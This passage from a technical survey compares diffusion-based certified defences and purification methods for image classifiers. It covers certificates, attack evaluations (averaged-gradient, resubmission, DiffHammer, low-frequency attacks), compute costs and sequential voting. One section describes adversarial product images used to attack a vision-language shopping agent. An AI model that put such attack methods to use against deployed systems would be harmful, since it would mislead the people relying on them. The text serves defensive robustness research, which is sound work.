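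The method in that paper trains the classifier on especially harmful errors. It draws Gaussian noise and shifts each value slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. It then denoises the resulting image and trains the classifier to label it correctly. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 to 64%, compared with 54% without fine-tuning and 59% with ordinary fine-tuning. The test used only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points.

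Xiao and colleagues deliberately used classifiers that had not been fine-tuned, so their results don't show whether voting would help a fine-tuned classifier as much. The gains from voting and fine-tuning may overlap, since both methods correct labels that denoising errors have changed.

### Local smoothing around one denoised image

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, also run several inner trials per noisy copy, but they move the randomness from denoising to classification. They denoise each copy once and classify the result many times, because denoising is much slower. In their ImageNet test, denoising the 10,000 copies of one image took 553 seconds and classifying them took 11.

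1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input and denoise it in one shot.
2. Make m versions of the denoised image, each with new, weaker Gaussian noise.
3. Classify all m versions, average their class scores and return the class with the highest average.
4. Count this label once and repeat from step 1 for the next noisy copy.

The classifier must handle the noise added in step 2, so Zhang and colleagues use classifiers trained on noisy images. For classifiers with simple noise training, the best local noise level was close to the training noise level. For those that also had adversarial training, a local noise level of about half of σ worked best.

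On CIFAR-10, DiffSmooth certified 65.6% at radius 0.5, 57.0% at 0.75 and 43.6% at 1.0, while DensePure certified 64.6%, 50.4% and 37.4%. DiffSmooth used one denoiser call per copy and a fairly small convolutional network, although that network was trained with additional unlabelled images. The same network without denoising or local smoothing certified 63.2%, 52.6% and 39.4%, so much of the lead over DensePure at large radii comes from the classifier's training. On ImageNet, DiffSmooth certified 53.0% at radius 1.5, close to DensePure's 54.6%.

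Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with m and that DiffSmooth beat one-shot denoising at similar total compute, which is a fairer comparison than equal N. The results suggest that inner trials can be useful even if they don't come from the reverse diffusion process.

DiffSmooth's m inner trials, however, all add noise to the same denoised image, so they do not sample different possible originals. If denoising has turned a panda into a bear, local noise will seldom restore the panda, but a new reverse run from the same noisy copy might. DiffSmooth therefore mainly removes errors caused by small flaws in a denoised image near a class boundary.

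Shpilevskiy and colleagues object that DiffSmooth rests on much stronger assumptions than ordinary randomized smoothing and call this risky against attackers. Their objection applies more to DiffSmooth's theory than to its certificate. Zhang and colleagues' theorems assume a limit on the score and bound how far a denoised image can be from the original, but the bound is loose because one of its terms alone is at least as large as the typical length of the added Gaussian noise. The certification algorithm counts one label per noisy copy and applies the usual formula without using these theorems, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers it just as it covers DensePure.

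### Comparing classes under the same noise

Chen and colleagues' noised diffusion classifier chooses the class label that most helps the diffusion model denoise. It uses neither the reverse process nor a separate classifier.

The stronger of their two versions first makes a one-shot estimate of the clean image from the noisy copy. It then adds more noise to the noisy copy itself, to reach many later timesteps, and denoises each result once for every class. Each class's score depends on the squared distances between its new estimates and the first one, summed over the timesteps with fixed weights. The method predicts the class with the smallest total.

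The random noise makes each total uncertain, but only the differences between classes matter. Chen and colleagues therefore use the same noisy images for every class. If two totals each have variance v and correlation ρ, their difference has variance

2v(1 − ρ)

With independent noise, ρ is 0 and the variance is 2v. With shared noise and a correlation of 0.99, the variance is a hundredth of that, so the same precision takes a hundredth of the samples. In one CIFAR-10 test, sharing the noise made it possible to use as few as eight timesteps without losing accuracy. Shared noise helps when comparing classes because errors common to both cancel. The earlier warning about shared seeds still applies to voting, where errors need to be independent to average out.

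With 1,000 timesteps, the method certified 82.2% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5, 54.5% at 0.75 and 38.2% at 1.0. It certified more than DensePure at all four radii, although it used 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000.

With ten classes and 1,000 timesteps, it takes 10,000 denoiser calls per copy, or 100 million per image, compared with DensePure's 40 million. With 100 timesteps it takes 10 million, a quarter of DensePure's total. Chen and colleagues give totals ten times higher for both methods, but the ratio is the same. The 100-timestep version was still ahead of DensePure at radius 0.25, with 80.7%, about equal at 0.75, with 50.8%, and behind at 1.0, with 35.2%.

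Computation grows with the number of classes, so for ImageNet the method quickly rules out most classes before comparing the rest in detail. On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, it reached 38.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

That test is also a rare case where DensePure did worse than one-shot denoising. With a small classifier trained without additional data, DensePure certified 35.4% of images at radius 0.25 and 29.3% at 0.5, against 37.5% and 30.7% for one-shot denoising. It was ahead only at 0.75 and above, with 26.0% against 24.6% at 0.75. The differences are about as large as the sampling error for 512 images. Still, their direction is what one would expect with a weak classifier, because a wrong class then leads in more of the noisy copies and voting strengthens that lead.

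### Where certified accuracy stands

The next table compares the main CIFAR-10 results by certified accuracy (in percent) at four radii and by the number of denoiser calls per noisy copy.

| Method | Calls | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure (2022) | 400 | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| One-shot, fine-tuned transformer (2022) | 1 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| DiffSmooth (2023) | 1 | 76.2 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 43.6 |
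| Noised diffusion classifier (2024) | 10,000 | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |
| One-shot, trained on harmful noise (2025) | 1 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

DensePure does not have the highest figure at any of these radii. Noised diffusion classifiers lead at 0.25 and 0.5, and DiffSmooth leads at 0.75. The one-shot method from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* leads at 1.0, even though its classifier is a small convolutional network.

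DensePure has stayed more competitive on ImageNet. Its certified accuracy is 77.8%, 67.0% and 42.2% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, compared with 74%, 64% and 40% for the 2025 method. The 2025 method is ahead at radius 1.5, with 56% against 54.6%, and at 3.0, with 29% against 25.8%. All of these gaps are within the sampling error of a 100-image test. The 2025 method used a classifier less than a third the size of DensePure's and one denoiser call per copy.

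Papers report accuracy to a tenth of a percent, but comparisons between them are less precise than that. Three groups ran the same one-shot method on ImageNet at σ = 1.0 with the same diffusion model and type of classifier. At radius 0.5, Xiao and colleagues got 57.8%, Carlini and colleagues 50.0% and Sun and colleagues 47.8%. This ten-point range is wider than most gaps between competing methods.

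The usual tables also report the result from the best noise level at each radius, so no single classifier achieves all the results in a row. DensePure's 77.8% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 requires σ = 0.25, which certifies nothing at radius 1.0. Its 42.2% at radius 2.0 requires σ = 1.0, which gives only 61.4% at radius 0.5.

Sun and colleagues choose σ separately for each image. One smoothed model predicts the best noise level and certifies a radius within which that prediction cannot change. A second model then classifies the image at that level and certifies its label as usual. The smaller of the two radii holds for the whole system, and each certificate gets half of the permitted error rate α. On ImageNet, a single system's certified accuracy was 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. It beat the best previous variable-noise method at the two smaller radii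 (55.8% and 41.0%) but did worse at the largest (25.2%). On CIFAR-10, choosing the noise level increased certification time by about 60%. Both models use one-shot denoising, but the theorem does not require it for the classifier, so a vote over K draws could replace it there.

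## Attack experiments: when a vote helps and when it fails

Certified accuracy counts only images whose robustness has been proved, so it is a lower bound on a classifier's robustness. Attack experiments give an upper bound. Researchers alter test images within a stated limit and measure the share that the classifier still labels correctly, called the robust accuracy. A better attack may lower it.

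Most attack experiments limit the change to each pixel value rather than the Euclidean distance. The usual limits are 8/255 of the brightness range on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Most experiments also test DiffPure and related methods rather than DensePure. A vote with DiffPure repeats the whole purification, so q in this section is the probability that one full purification run on a given image leads to the right label.

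### Why a random defence is hard to test

Researchers usually assume an attacker who knows both networks and all the settings. The attacker computes a gradient, which shows how small changes to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. They then change the image slightly to increase that error, and repeat the process. A random defence produces a different gradient on every run, and a change that fools one run may not fool the next. Attackers therefore average the gradients over many runs to find a change that works on average.

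Early attacks overstated DiffPure's robustness because they used inaccurate gradients. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. They computed gradients with an indirect numerical method because the ordinary method needs too much memory over many denoising steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed ordinary gradients through a shortened purification process and measured 46.8% accuracy. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.8% with gradients through the full process, and Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, measured 48.1%.

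Small programming errors can have the same effect. Kassis and colleagues found that a standard software library rounds the timesteps slightly differently from the code that computes the gradients. On their test image, this mismatch produced a relative gradient error of 100% over 100 purification steps. An attack with such gradients is close to a random search, which rarely finds adversarial examples.

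If an attack lowers q to 0.6 on some image, a test with one run per image counts that image as robust 60% of the time. Over a large test set, this randomness averages out, and the score estimates the mean of q. But the mean isn't enough to predict how accurate a vote would be, because that depends on how q varies between images.

Luck matters more if the attacker tests the image after every step and stops at the first error. Even if q, the probability that one run gives the right label, stays at 0.95, 100 tests with one run each produce at least one error with probability 0.994. The attack then counts as a success, although the altered image would usually get the right label.

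### Forty runs on clean and attacked images

Lee and Kim tested whether combining several purification runs helps. They used 512 CIFAR-10 images, an attack of 200 steps and gradients averaged over 20 runs. At the heavier of two noise levels, timestep 200 of 1,000, combining 40 runs raised clean accuracy by 8.17 percentage points over a single run, while robust accuracy stayed about the same. In randomized smoothing terms, timestep 200 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.36 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

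The difference comes from how the attack changes q. On a clean image under heavy noise, single runs often go wrong, but the right class usually still leads, so a vote recovers it. The attack is designed to remove that lead. In a related test at the same noise level, single runs were right on about 50% of attacked images. If half of the attacked images had q = 0.8 and the other half had q = 0.2, an 11-run vote would be right on 98.8% of the first half and 1.2% of the second, so accuracy would stay at 50%. If an attack pushes q below ½ on most images, voting doesn't help on those images and can lower overall accuracy.

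Averaged gradients also suit an attack on a vote better than one on a single run. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, point out that such an attack optimises against the average of many runs but is usually tested on one new run. They compare this to a transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares the image on one model and uses it on another. A vote over many runs removes most of the mismatch, because its result depends on nearly the same average that the attacker optimised against.

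Lee and Kim's improved defence purifies the image eight times in a row, with little noise at first and more later, and combines ten runs of the whole sequence. Its robust accuracy was 55.8%, nine points above DiffPure's. They changed both the schedule and the number of runs, but accuracy stayed level with 40 runs, which suggests that most of the gain came from the schedule. A classifier of the same type with adversarial training and no purification reached 66.0%.

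### Sending the same image again

A random defence also lets an attacker send the same image repeatedly until one run fails, which is called resubmission. This matters wherever one success is enough, as with a login check or a spam filter.

If q = 0.9 and each submission gets one new run, the defence labels all 20 submissions correctly with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. With two classes and the same q, the binomial formula gives an 11-run vote an error rate of about 3 in 10,000, so the vote labels all 20 submissions correctly with probability 0.994.

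| q | Single run | 11-run vote | 101-run vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.994 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.6 | 0.00004 | 0.003 | about 0.65 |

Voting therefore protects well against resubmission when the right class has a large lead, but a narrow lead requires a vote over very many runs. If q is below ½, a vote helps the attacker, who will usually succeed on the first attempt. A service could store its answer to each image and return it if the image is resubmitted, but an attacker can get new runs by slightly changing one pixel.

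Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, measured this risk on CIFAR-10 by counting an image as robust only if all ten runs gave the right label. Without an attack, DiffPure was right in 91.0% of runs, but it was right in all ten runs for only 76.6% of images. All the errors came from the other 23.4% of images, which were misclassified in about 38% of their runs on average. A vote would classify many of these images correctly, which fits the rise in clean accuracy that Lee and Kim observed.

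Failures are harder to outvote under attack. With a limit of 4/255 per pixel value, Wang and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 66.6% over single runs and 35.2% under the ten-run rule. Images with at least one failure failed in roughly half their runs. At the usual limit of 8/255, DiffPure classified 46.3% of the images correctly in some of the ten runs and incorrectly in others. A test with one run per image overestimated DiffPure's robustness to ten submissions by 17.9 percentage points.

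If the runs fall into two groups with different weaknesses, a perturbation that follows the average gradient can fail to fool either group. Wang and colleagues prove that this happens when the best perturbations for the two groups are far enough apart. Their attack, also called DiffHammer, instead looks for the largest group of runs that a single perturbation can fool and concentrates on that group. Even a small group is enough if the attacker can resubmit the same input until a run is fooled, but to defeat a two-class vote over many runs, the group must include more than half of them.

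### Majority votes under a stronger attack

Kassis and colleagues tested the vote on 256 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They attacked DiffPure and GDMP, a variant that also steers each denoising step towards the input image. The attack used corrected gradients and ran for up to 100 steps, stopping as soon as it succeeded. They scored it under two rules. The first required only one run to give a wrong label, as in resubmission, while the second required the most frequent label to be wrong.

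The next table gives robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 for different numbers of runs.

| Runs | DiffPure, every run right | DiffPure, majority right | GDMP, every run right | GDMP, majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 17.2 | 39.5 | 7.0 | 16.8 |
| 128 | 17.6 | 47.7 | 5.5 | 32.8 |

On unattacked images, a vote over 128 runs was right 92.2% of the time with either purifier. On attacked images, the vote recovers part of the lost accuracy, but more than half still get a wrong label. Using more than 128 runs brought hardly any gain. On ImageNet, votes over eight runs were right on 75% to 77% of clean images and 30% to 33% of attacked ones. All eight runs were right on 12% to 21% of the attacked images.

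These gains seem to conflict with Lee and Kim's finding that more runs left robust accuracy unchanged. The scoring rules may explain much of the difference. Lee and Kim purified only the finished adversarial image, so lucky and unlucky runs average out over the test set. Kassis and colleagues let the attack stop at any of 100 steps, so one unlucky run at any step could count against the defence. Larger votes make such errors less likely. At q = 0.6, an 11-run vote is wrong a quarter of the time and a 101-run vote 2% of the time. Part of the increase from 35.2% to 47.7% therefore probably comes from images on which the right class remained the most likely result throughout the attack.

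The attack at 128 runs was also stronger, because Kassis and colleagues averaged its gradients over all 128 runs instead of ten. Accuracy still rose, so the larger vote evidently reduced chance errors by more than the better gradients helped the attacker.

Kassis and colleagues found no advantage in DiffHammer's selective approach once the gradients were correct. Against a ten-run vote on DiffPure, DiffHammer left 38.3% accuracy and the standard attack left 39.5%, a difference of three images. Against GDMP, DiffHammer was clearly weaker, leaving 25.4% accuracy compared with 16.8% for the standard attack. One would expect this if a majority vote requires the attacker to fool most runs rather than the easiest group.

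They attribute their attack's success to its effect on the diffusion model. Gradients that pass through the whole purification help find weaknesses in the classifier, but they also steer the denoising network towards images of the wrong class, so the draws no longer follow the true posterior.

However, the measured accuracy does not prove this explanation. Altering the input also moves the exact posterior, as in the two-class example on a line, and the classifier may mislabel realistic images. A vote fails in all three cases because most runs give the wrong class.

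### When the attacker knows the noise

Several groups have asked how much of DiffPure's remaining robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the random noise. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker the exact noise samples the defence would use. They compared a standard reverse process with a deterministic one, which leaves only the forward noise random.

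An attacker who knew only the forward noise could remove almost all robustness from the deterministic version. The standard version kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the reverse noise. The randomness in the reverse process therefore protects the classifier even when the attacker knows the noisy copy. DensePure votes over this randomness.

Yuezhang and Wei ran a similar test with fixed random seeds and report the following robust accuracies in percent.

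| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| New noise in every run | 71.9 | 63.7 |
| New noise, attacker averages over runs | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| Same known noise in attack and test | 23.7 | 29.5 |

The ImageNet attack used approximate gradients, so the two columns are not directly comparable. In both columns, fixing the noise removed more than half of the accuracy the defence had kept under the simple attack.

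A perturbation made for one seed works poorly on another. When Yuezhang and Wei prepared the attack with one fixed seed and tested it with another, accuracy was 77.4% on CIFAR-10 and 66.3% on ImageNet. The perturbations for two seeds had a correlation of only 0.08, so they pointed in nearly unrelated directions. An averaged attack had a correlation of 0.17 with the best perturbation for a given seed.

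They explain the low correlation by the noise's strong effect on each purified image. Changing the seed caused about 170 times as much variance as attack-sized changes to the input. With the seed fixed, purification shrank the differences between nearby inputs to about a quarter of their original size. Robust accuracy under known noise was higher when purification shrank these differences more, and they attribute the robustness that remains in that test to this shrinkage.

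Yuezhang and Wei count only this remainder as genuine robustness and attribute the rest to the attack's failure to find good gradients. One can object that a defender who uses new, secret noise for every image denies the attacker the best perturbation, and that this protection is real. The dispute matters less for a large vote, because the label depends less on the individual seeds as the number of runs grows, until only the class with the highest probability matters. Voting therefore removes most of the protection that comes from secrecy but keeps the protection that comes from a lead in q.

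The seeds still need protection in practice. If every run in the vote used the same seed, the vote would have the weakness shown in the last row of the table. If the vote used 40 different seeds and an attacker knew them all, the attacker would have to fool many of the runs with one perturbation, which should be harder than fooling one run. But the attacker could average the gradients over the same runs that the defence will use, with no sampling error. Neither group tested such a vote.

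Liu and colleagues also tried to improve purification itself by training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations mixed with Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, this raised DiffPure's single-run accuracy under their strongest attack from 48.9% to 55.8% when the attacker did not know the noise, and accuracy also improved when the attacker did. On ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 35.3% to 35.8%. This training can move images across the threshold q = ½, which additional votes cannot do.

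### Smooth perturbations

The strongest attack in *DiffBreak* makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. Ordinary attacks change each pixel separately, and the noise added before denoising hides much of that fine detail. A smooth change is harder to remove because natural images also contain broad variations in colour and brightness, which a denoiser must preserve. Kassis and colleagues limited the attack by a learned measure of how different two images look to a person, rather than by the change in each pixel value.

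Voting gave almost no protection. On CIFAR-10, votes over 128 runs were right on 0% to 3.1% of attacked images, depending on the purifier and classifier. On ImageNet, votes over eight runs were right on at most 0.4%. The same systems correctly labelled 72% to 93% of clean images. In terms of q, the attack put a wrong class ahead on nearly every image.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, repeated the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10. Both one-shot denoising and a DiffPure-type purifier had 0.0% robust accuracy. The test used only 64 images, in three trials, but its result is consistent with the original.

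Their own method, TARO, denoises the image at high and low noise levels, combines the results into a target, moves the image towards that target and repeats. It does not send the image through the reverse process. The high-noise result supplies the overall structure, and the low-noise result restores detail. The best version also uses a model of adversarial perturbations learned from examples. This version kept 90.1% accuracy under the low-frequency attack, compared with 85.4% for an older method with a similar perturbation model.

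These figures show that the attack does not defeat every diffusion-based defence, but they are upper limits on accuracy under attack. Without the perturbation model, TARO's accuracy was 88.3% against an attack that used a one-step approximation of the gradients, and 71.1% against a different attack that followed the full purification. With the perturbation model, accuracy under the fuller attack was 87.5% on 128 images.

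MimicDiffusion, an earlier defence, generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its developers reported 92.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues found that the published test had left out the gradients that pass through the guidance. When they included these, a majority vote over 128 runs classified only 25.8% of attacked images correctly, and all 128 runs were correct on 2.7%.

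### Attacked accuracy and certified accuracy

Low accuracy under these attacks does not contradict the certificates, because the perturbations are different. A change of 8/255 in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74

DensePure certified 37.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0, but a proof against every attack that changes each value by up to 8/255 would need radius 1.74. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, a change of 4/255 in every value has a length of 6.1, while a certificate from 10,000 noisy copies at σ = 1.0 cannot exceed 3.2. DensePure certified about a quarter of ImageNet images at radius 3.0, which covers a change of only about 2/255 in every value.

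The same calculation shows why DiffPure's noise does not mask the attack. Its usual setting on CIFAR-10 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.17, more than five times the permitted change in any one value, but small changes to thousands of values add up. The attacked images that Yuezhang and Wei measured were about 1.08 from the originals in Euclidean distance, so the attack moved the centre of the cloud of noisy images by about six standard deviations. The largest radius that 10,000 copies could certify at this noise level is 0.54, so the attack lies far outside it.

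Some experiments do limit the attack by Euclidean distance. At distance 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim measured 79.5% robust accuracy for DiffPure, and DensePure's certified accuracy is 64.6%. The first figure is an upper bound on DiffPure's true robust accuracy, and the second is a lower bound on DensePure's. The two systems use different classifiers and noise levels, so the true value for either one need not lie between these figures. An attack on DensePure at the same σ would give an upper bound for that system.

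A small vote also provides far less evidence than a certificate requires. Voting over full DiffPure runs is a small version of the outer count in randomized smoothing, with one draw per noisy copy. If all ten runs agree, the lower bound on their label's probability at α = 0.001 is 0.501, which certifies a radius of almost zero. If 128 runs all agree, the bound is 0.947 and the radius at σ = 0.17 is about 0.28.

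A valid certificate does not prevent an attacker from resubmitting an input until it gets a wrong label, because the certificate does not cover single runs. Near the edge of the certified radius, the right label's probability may be barely above ½, so an attacker could get a wrong label from nearly half of all single DensePure runs. Preventing this requires a vote over many noisy copies for every submission, or a perturbation limit well inside the certified radius.

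## What the draws cost and how to use fewer

Each draw takes b passes through the diffusion network and one through the classifier. A vote over K draws therefore takes K × b denoiser calls and K classifier calls, and a certificate takes N times as many of each:

denoiser calls per certified image = N × K × b

classifier calls per certified image = N × K

The small first batch that picks the candidate label adds 1% at most.

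| Setting | Denoiser calls per noisy copy | One ImageNet image, N = 10,000 | One CIFAR-10 image, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot denoising | 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| DensePure, K = 10, b = 2 | 20 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| DensePure, K = 40, b = 10 | 400 | 4 million | 40 million |

In the DiffSmooth experiments, 10,000 denoiser calls on ImageNet took 553 seconds. At that speed, one-shot denoising needs about nine minutes to certify an image and DensePure needs 61 hours. Certifying 500 images with DensePure would take one GPU three and a half years. The classifier adds little to these times.

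Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes a lot of computation and suggest the setting in the middle row, which takes one-twentieth as much. With two ordinary convolutional classifiers on ImageNet, this setting still gave higher certified accuracy than one-shot denoising at all three noise levels.

### Waiting time and total compute

The 40 draws from one noisy copy don't depend on each other, so 40 processors can make them at the same time. The ten steps within a draw must run in order, because each starts from the image the previous one produced. With enough processors, a DensePure vote takes as long as ten denoiser calls instead of 400, but it still uses 400 calls' worth of computation and electricity.

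The noisy copies are also independent, so the 61-hour certificate could be spread over 400 processors and finished in about nine minutes, though it would still use 61 processor-hours. Reducing K or N therefore lowers the total processor time but not the shortest possible wait, while reducing b lowers both.

### Draws in front of a vision-language agent

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the time per draw and the accuracy of several purifiers in a more practical setting. In their test procedure, AgenticPure, they placed the purifiers in front of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text as input. The agent had to answer questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) and choose a requested product from five on a page in a simulated web shop.

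Lin and colleagues' main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, works like DiffPure but adds more noise to the part of the image that the model attends to most. The original version takes 200 denoising steps, and they also built a four-step version. Both process a large image as overlapping tiles of 256 × 256 pixels, the size the diffusion model accepts. A web-shop page of 960 × 540 pixels needs 15 tiles, so a four-step draw takes 60 passes through the network.

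Each draw in this study is a complete purification with its own forward noise, unlike in DensePure, where the draws share a noisy copy. For each purifier and task, Lin and colleagues chose the readout with the highest accuracy on clean development inputs. They kept that readout for the attacked inputs, so they couldn't pick whichever one did best under attack.

The next table shows by how many percentage points each purifier reduced accuracy on clean TextVQA images. SSNI and DiffCAP, two other diffusion purifiers, choose the noise level separately for each input.

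| Purifier | Readout | Loss, development set | Loss, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, 200 steps | mean of 4 draws | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps | mean of 4 draws | 10.8 | not reported |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps | vote over 20 draws | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| SSNI | vote over 10 draws | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| DiffCAP | vote over 8 draws | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps, image resized | vote over 8 draws | 35.7 | 41.5 |

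One draw on a TextVQA image took 63.70 seconds with 200 steps and 1.41 seconds with four. Twenty draws of four steps each, run one after another, therefore take 28 seconds, while four draws of 200 steps each take more than four minutes and lose more accuracy. The vote also requires 20 answers from the agent's model, which has eight billion parameters, so the compute used by the classifier calls is no longer negligible.

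The four-step purifier lost 10.8 points with the mean of four draws and 4.0 with a vote over 20. Both the rule and the number of draws changed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. The mean appears to be taken over the accuracy scores of the separate answers, since there is no obvious way to average free text. If so, 10.8 points is the average loss of a single draw, and averaging 20 draws would give about the same figure. The improvement would then come from voting, but a vote over five or ten draws might have achieved most of it. Lin and colleagues don't report votes of other sizes for this purifier.

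The small loss also depends on the agent. With an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the four-step purifier lost about 26 points on TextVQA.

Shrinking the whole image to 256 × 256 pixels reduces computation because a single tile then covers it. On web-shop pages, this cut the time per draw from 1.05 to 0.29 seconds. But resizing makes small text unreadable, and on TextVQA even a vote over eight draws lost 35.7 points. Every draw starts from the same shrunken image, so voting cannot recover the missing detail.

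In the web shop, Lin and colleagues attacked the photograph of one wrong product, changing each pixel value by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable. The four-step purifier, with the model's raw scores averaged over four draws, lost 3.0 points of accuracy on clean pages and kept 87.5% accuracy against attackers who knew the agent's model but not the purifier. JPEG compression and other simple filters with a similar clean loss kept at most 40.0%.

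Against an adaptive attack, the four-step purifier's accuracy fell to 57.5%. The attack followed gradients through every denoising step and averaged them over two noise samples at a time. Lin and colleagues then rescored the attacked pages with 32 new draws, and accuracy changed by at most 2.6 points, so the fall was not due to a few unlucky draws. With only 60 pages, the 95% interval runs from 45% to 70%. A stronger attack could lower accuracy further.

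Heavier noise helped far more against this attack. A variant with more noise outside the attended region kept 80.8% with the same four steps per draw, but it lost 5.3 points on clean pages instead of 3.0.

### Fewer steps per draw

The four-step purifier ran about 45 times faster than the 200-step one with no measurable loss. With the same readout on TextVQA, their clean losses differed by 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. On the attacked web-shop pages, they kept 87.5% and 88.3%, respectively. A simpler two-step purifier with one noise level kept 85.0%.

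Such short samplers don't necessarily suit DensePure. Lin and colleagues use DDIM, which in its standard form adds no noise between steps, so in DensePure it would produce K identical images.

Consistency models have the same limitation. A consistency model is a network trained to map a noisy image, in one call, to the clean image that a noise-free sampler would reach after many steps. The result is usually sharper than a one-shot estimate. Lei, Yam and colleagues published a one-step purifier of this kind in 2025.

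A one-step model can produce different images in two ways. The first is to add noise to its output and run it again, which restores randomness but takes two calls per draw. The second is to start every draw from a new noisy copy. For a certificate, each of these copies can count towards N, so no inner vote is needed. For an ordinary prediction, a vote over 20 such runs takes only 20 denoiser calls.

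DensePure can also save calls without changing its results. All K draws from one noisy copy begin with the same denoiser call, because the network receives the same image and timestep each time. The draws separate only when the sampler adds fresh noise afterwards. A program can therefore make this call once and reuse the output, which reduces the cost of a vote from K × b calls to

1 + K(b − 1)

At the standard setting, this saves 39 of 400 calls. With K = 10 and b = 2, it saves 9 of 20. The proportion saved is largest for short draws. For example, 40 draws of two steps would take 41 calls instead of 80. The draws keep the same distribution, so neither accuracy nor the certificate changes.

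### Ending a vote early

A vote is settled once the leader's margin exceeds the number of draws left. Suppose the first 28 of 40 draws give 20 votes to "panda", 7 to "bear" and 1 to "dog". Even if all 12 remaining draws went to "bear", it would have only 19 votes. At ten steps per draw, stopping here saves 120 denoiser calls. It cannot change the label, so every accuracy figure and certificate for the full vote still applies.

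With two classes, however, this rule saves at most 19 of the 40 draws, because a label needs 21 votes to guarantee a majority. When the votes are unanimous, the result is usually predictable well before the 21st draw.

Running the binomial test after every draw and stopping as soon as it passes raises the error rate above the intended limit. At α = 0.05, this procedure could stop at 6 to 0, 8 to 1 or 10 to 2. If the two labels are equally likely, the chance that at least one test passes within 40 draws is about 15%, three times the limit, and stopping prevents later draws from correcting the error. With no limit on the number of draws, a false pass is certain eventually.

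A sequential test avoids this by accounting for all the checks from the start. Abraham Wald developed the standard one in the 1940s. For two labels, it comes down to drawing until one label leads by a fixed number of votes, d. Its reliability is easy to work out. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right label ahead by d, and swap the two labels throughout. The new sequence ends with the wrong label ahead by d, and it is less likely by a factor of (q/(1 − q))ᵈ. The same factor applies to every such pair of sequences, so

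P(right label wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)ᵈ)

Each draw adds 2q − 1 to the right label's lead on average, so the average number of draws is the average final lead divided by 2q − 1.

The next table compares a vote over 40 draws with a rule that stops when one class leads by six votes. The third column gives the average number of draws if the 40-draw vote stops once the remaining draws can't change the winner.

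| q | Right, 40 draws | Average draws until settled | Right, lead of six | Average draws, lead of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | above 99.99% | 22 | above 99.99% | 7 |
| 0.8 | above 99.99% | 26 | 99.98% | 10 |
| 0.6 | 89.8% | 34 | 91.9% | 25 |
| 0.55 | 74% | 36 | 77% | 32 |
| 0.3 | 0.4% | 30 | 0.6% | 15 |

At q = 0.6, the lead rule is slightly more reliable than 40 draws and uses 25 on average. At q = 0.8, it uses only ten. It uses fewer draws on easy copies and more on close ones, where they are more useful. It doesn't correct the result on copies where a wrong class leads, but it reaches the wrong answer with fewer draws.

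The average number of draws peaks at 36, when the two labels are equally likely, so an attacker can slow the system down by making an image ambiguous. Individual votes can run much longer than the average, but setting a maximum number of draws limits the delay. The lead rule also doesn't bound the error rate for every q. As q approaches ½, the wrong label wins almost half the time, so a user has to decide in advance the smallest margin the rule should handle.

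The lead rule needs its own certificate because, unlike a vote that stops once the result is settled, it can return a different label from the 40-draw vote.

Horváth and colleagues tested a similar shortcut on ensembles of ten networks for CIFAR-10. If the first five networks agreed, they skipped the other five. Certification ran 1.6 times faster, and the average certified radius stayed the same. Checking for agreement after only two networks made certification 3.25 times faster and kept 81% of the ensemble's gain over a single network.

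The same shortcut would work for draws. The first five draws agree on the wrong class about 1% of the time at q = 0.6 and about 0.03% at q = 0.8. But at q = 0.6 they agree on the right class only 8% of the time, so most close copies would still need the full vote.

A vote that can stop early can't run all its draws in parallel, because the program has to check some results before deciding whether to continue. For a single prediction, it can make the draws in batches of perhaps eight and waste a few. Certification mostly avoids this problem because the program can make one draw from each of many noisy copies at once, replacing copies with new ones as their votes finish. This keeps the processors busy even though each vote proceeds one draw at a time.

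### Fewer noisy copies

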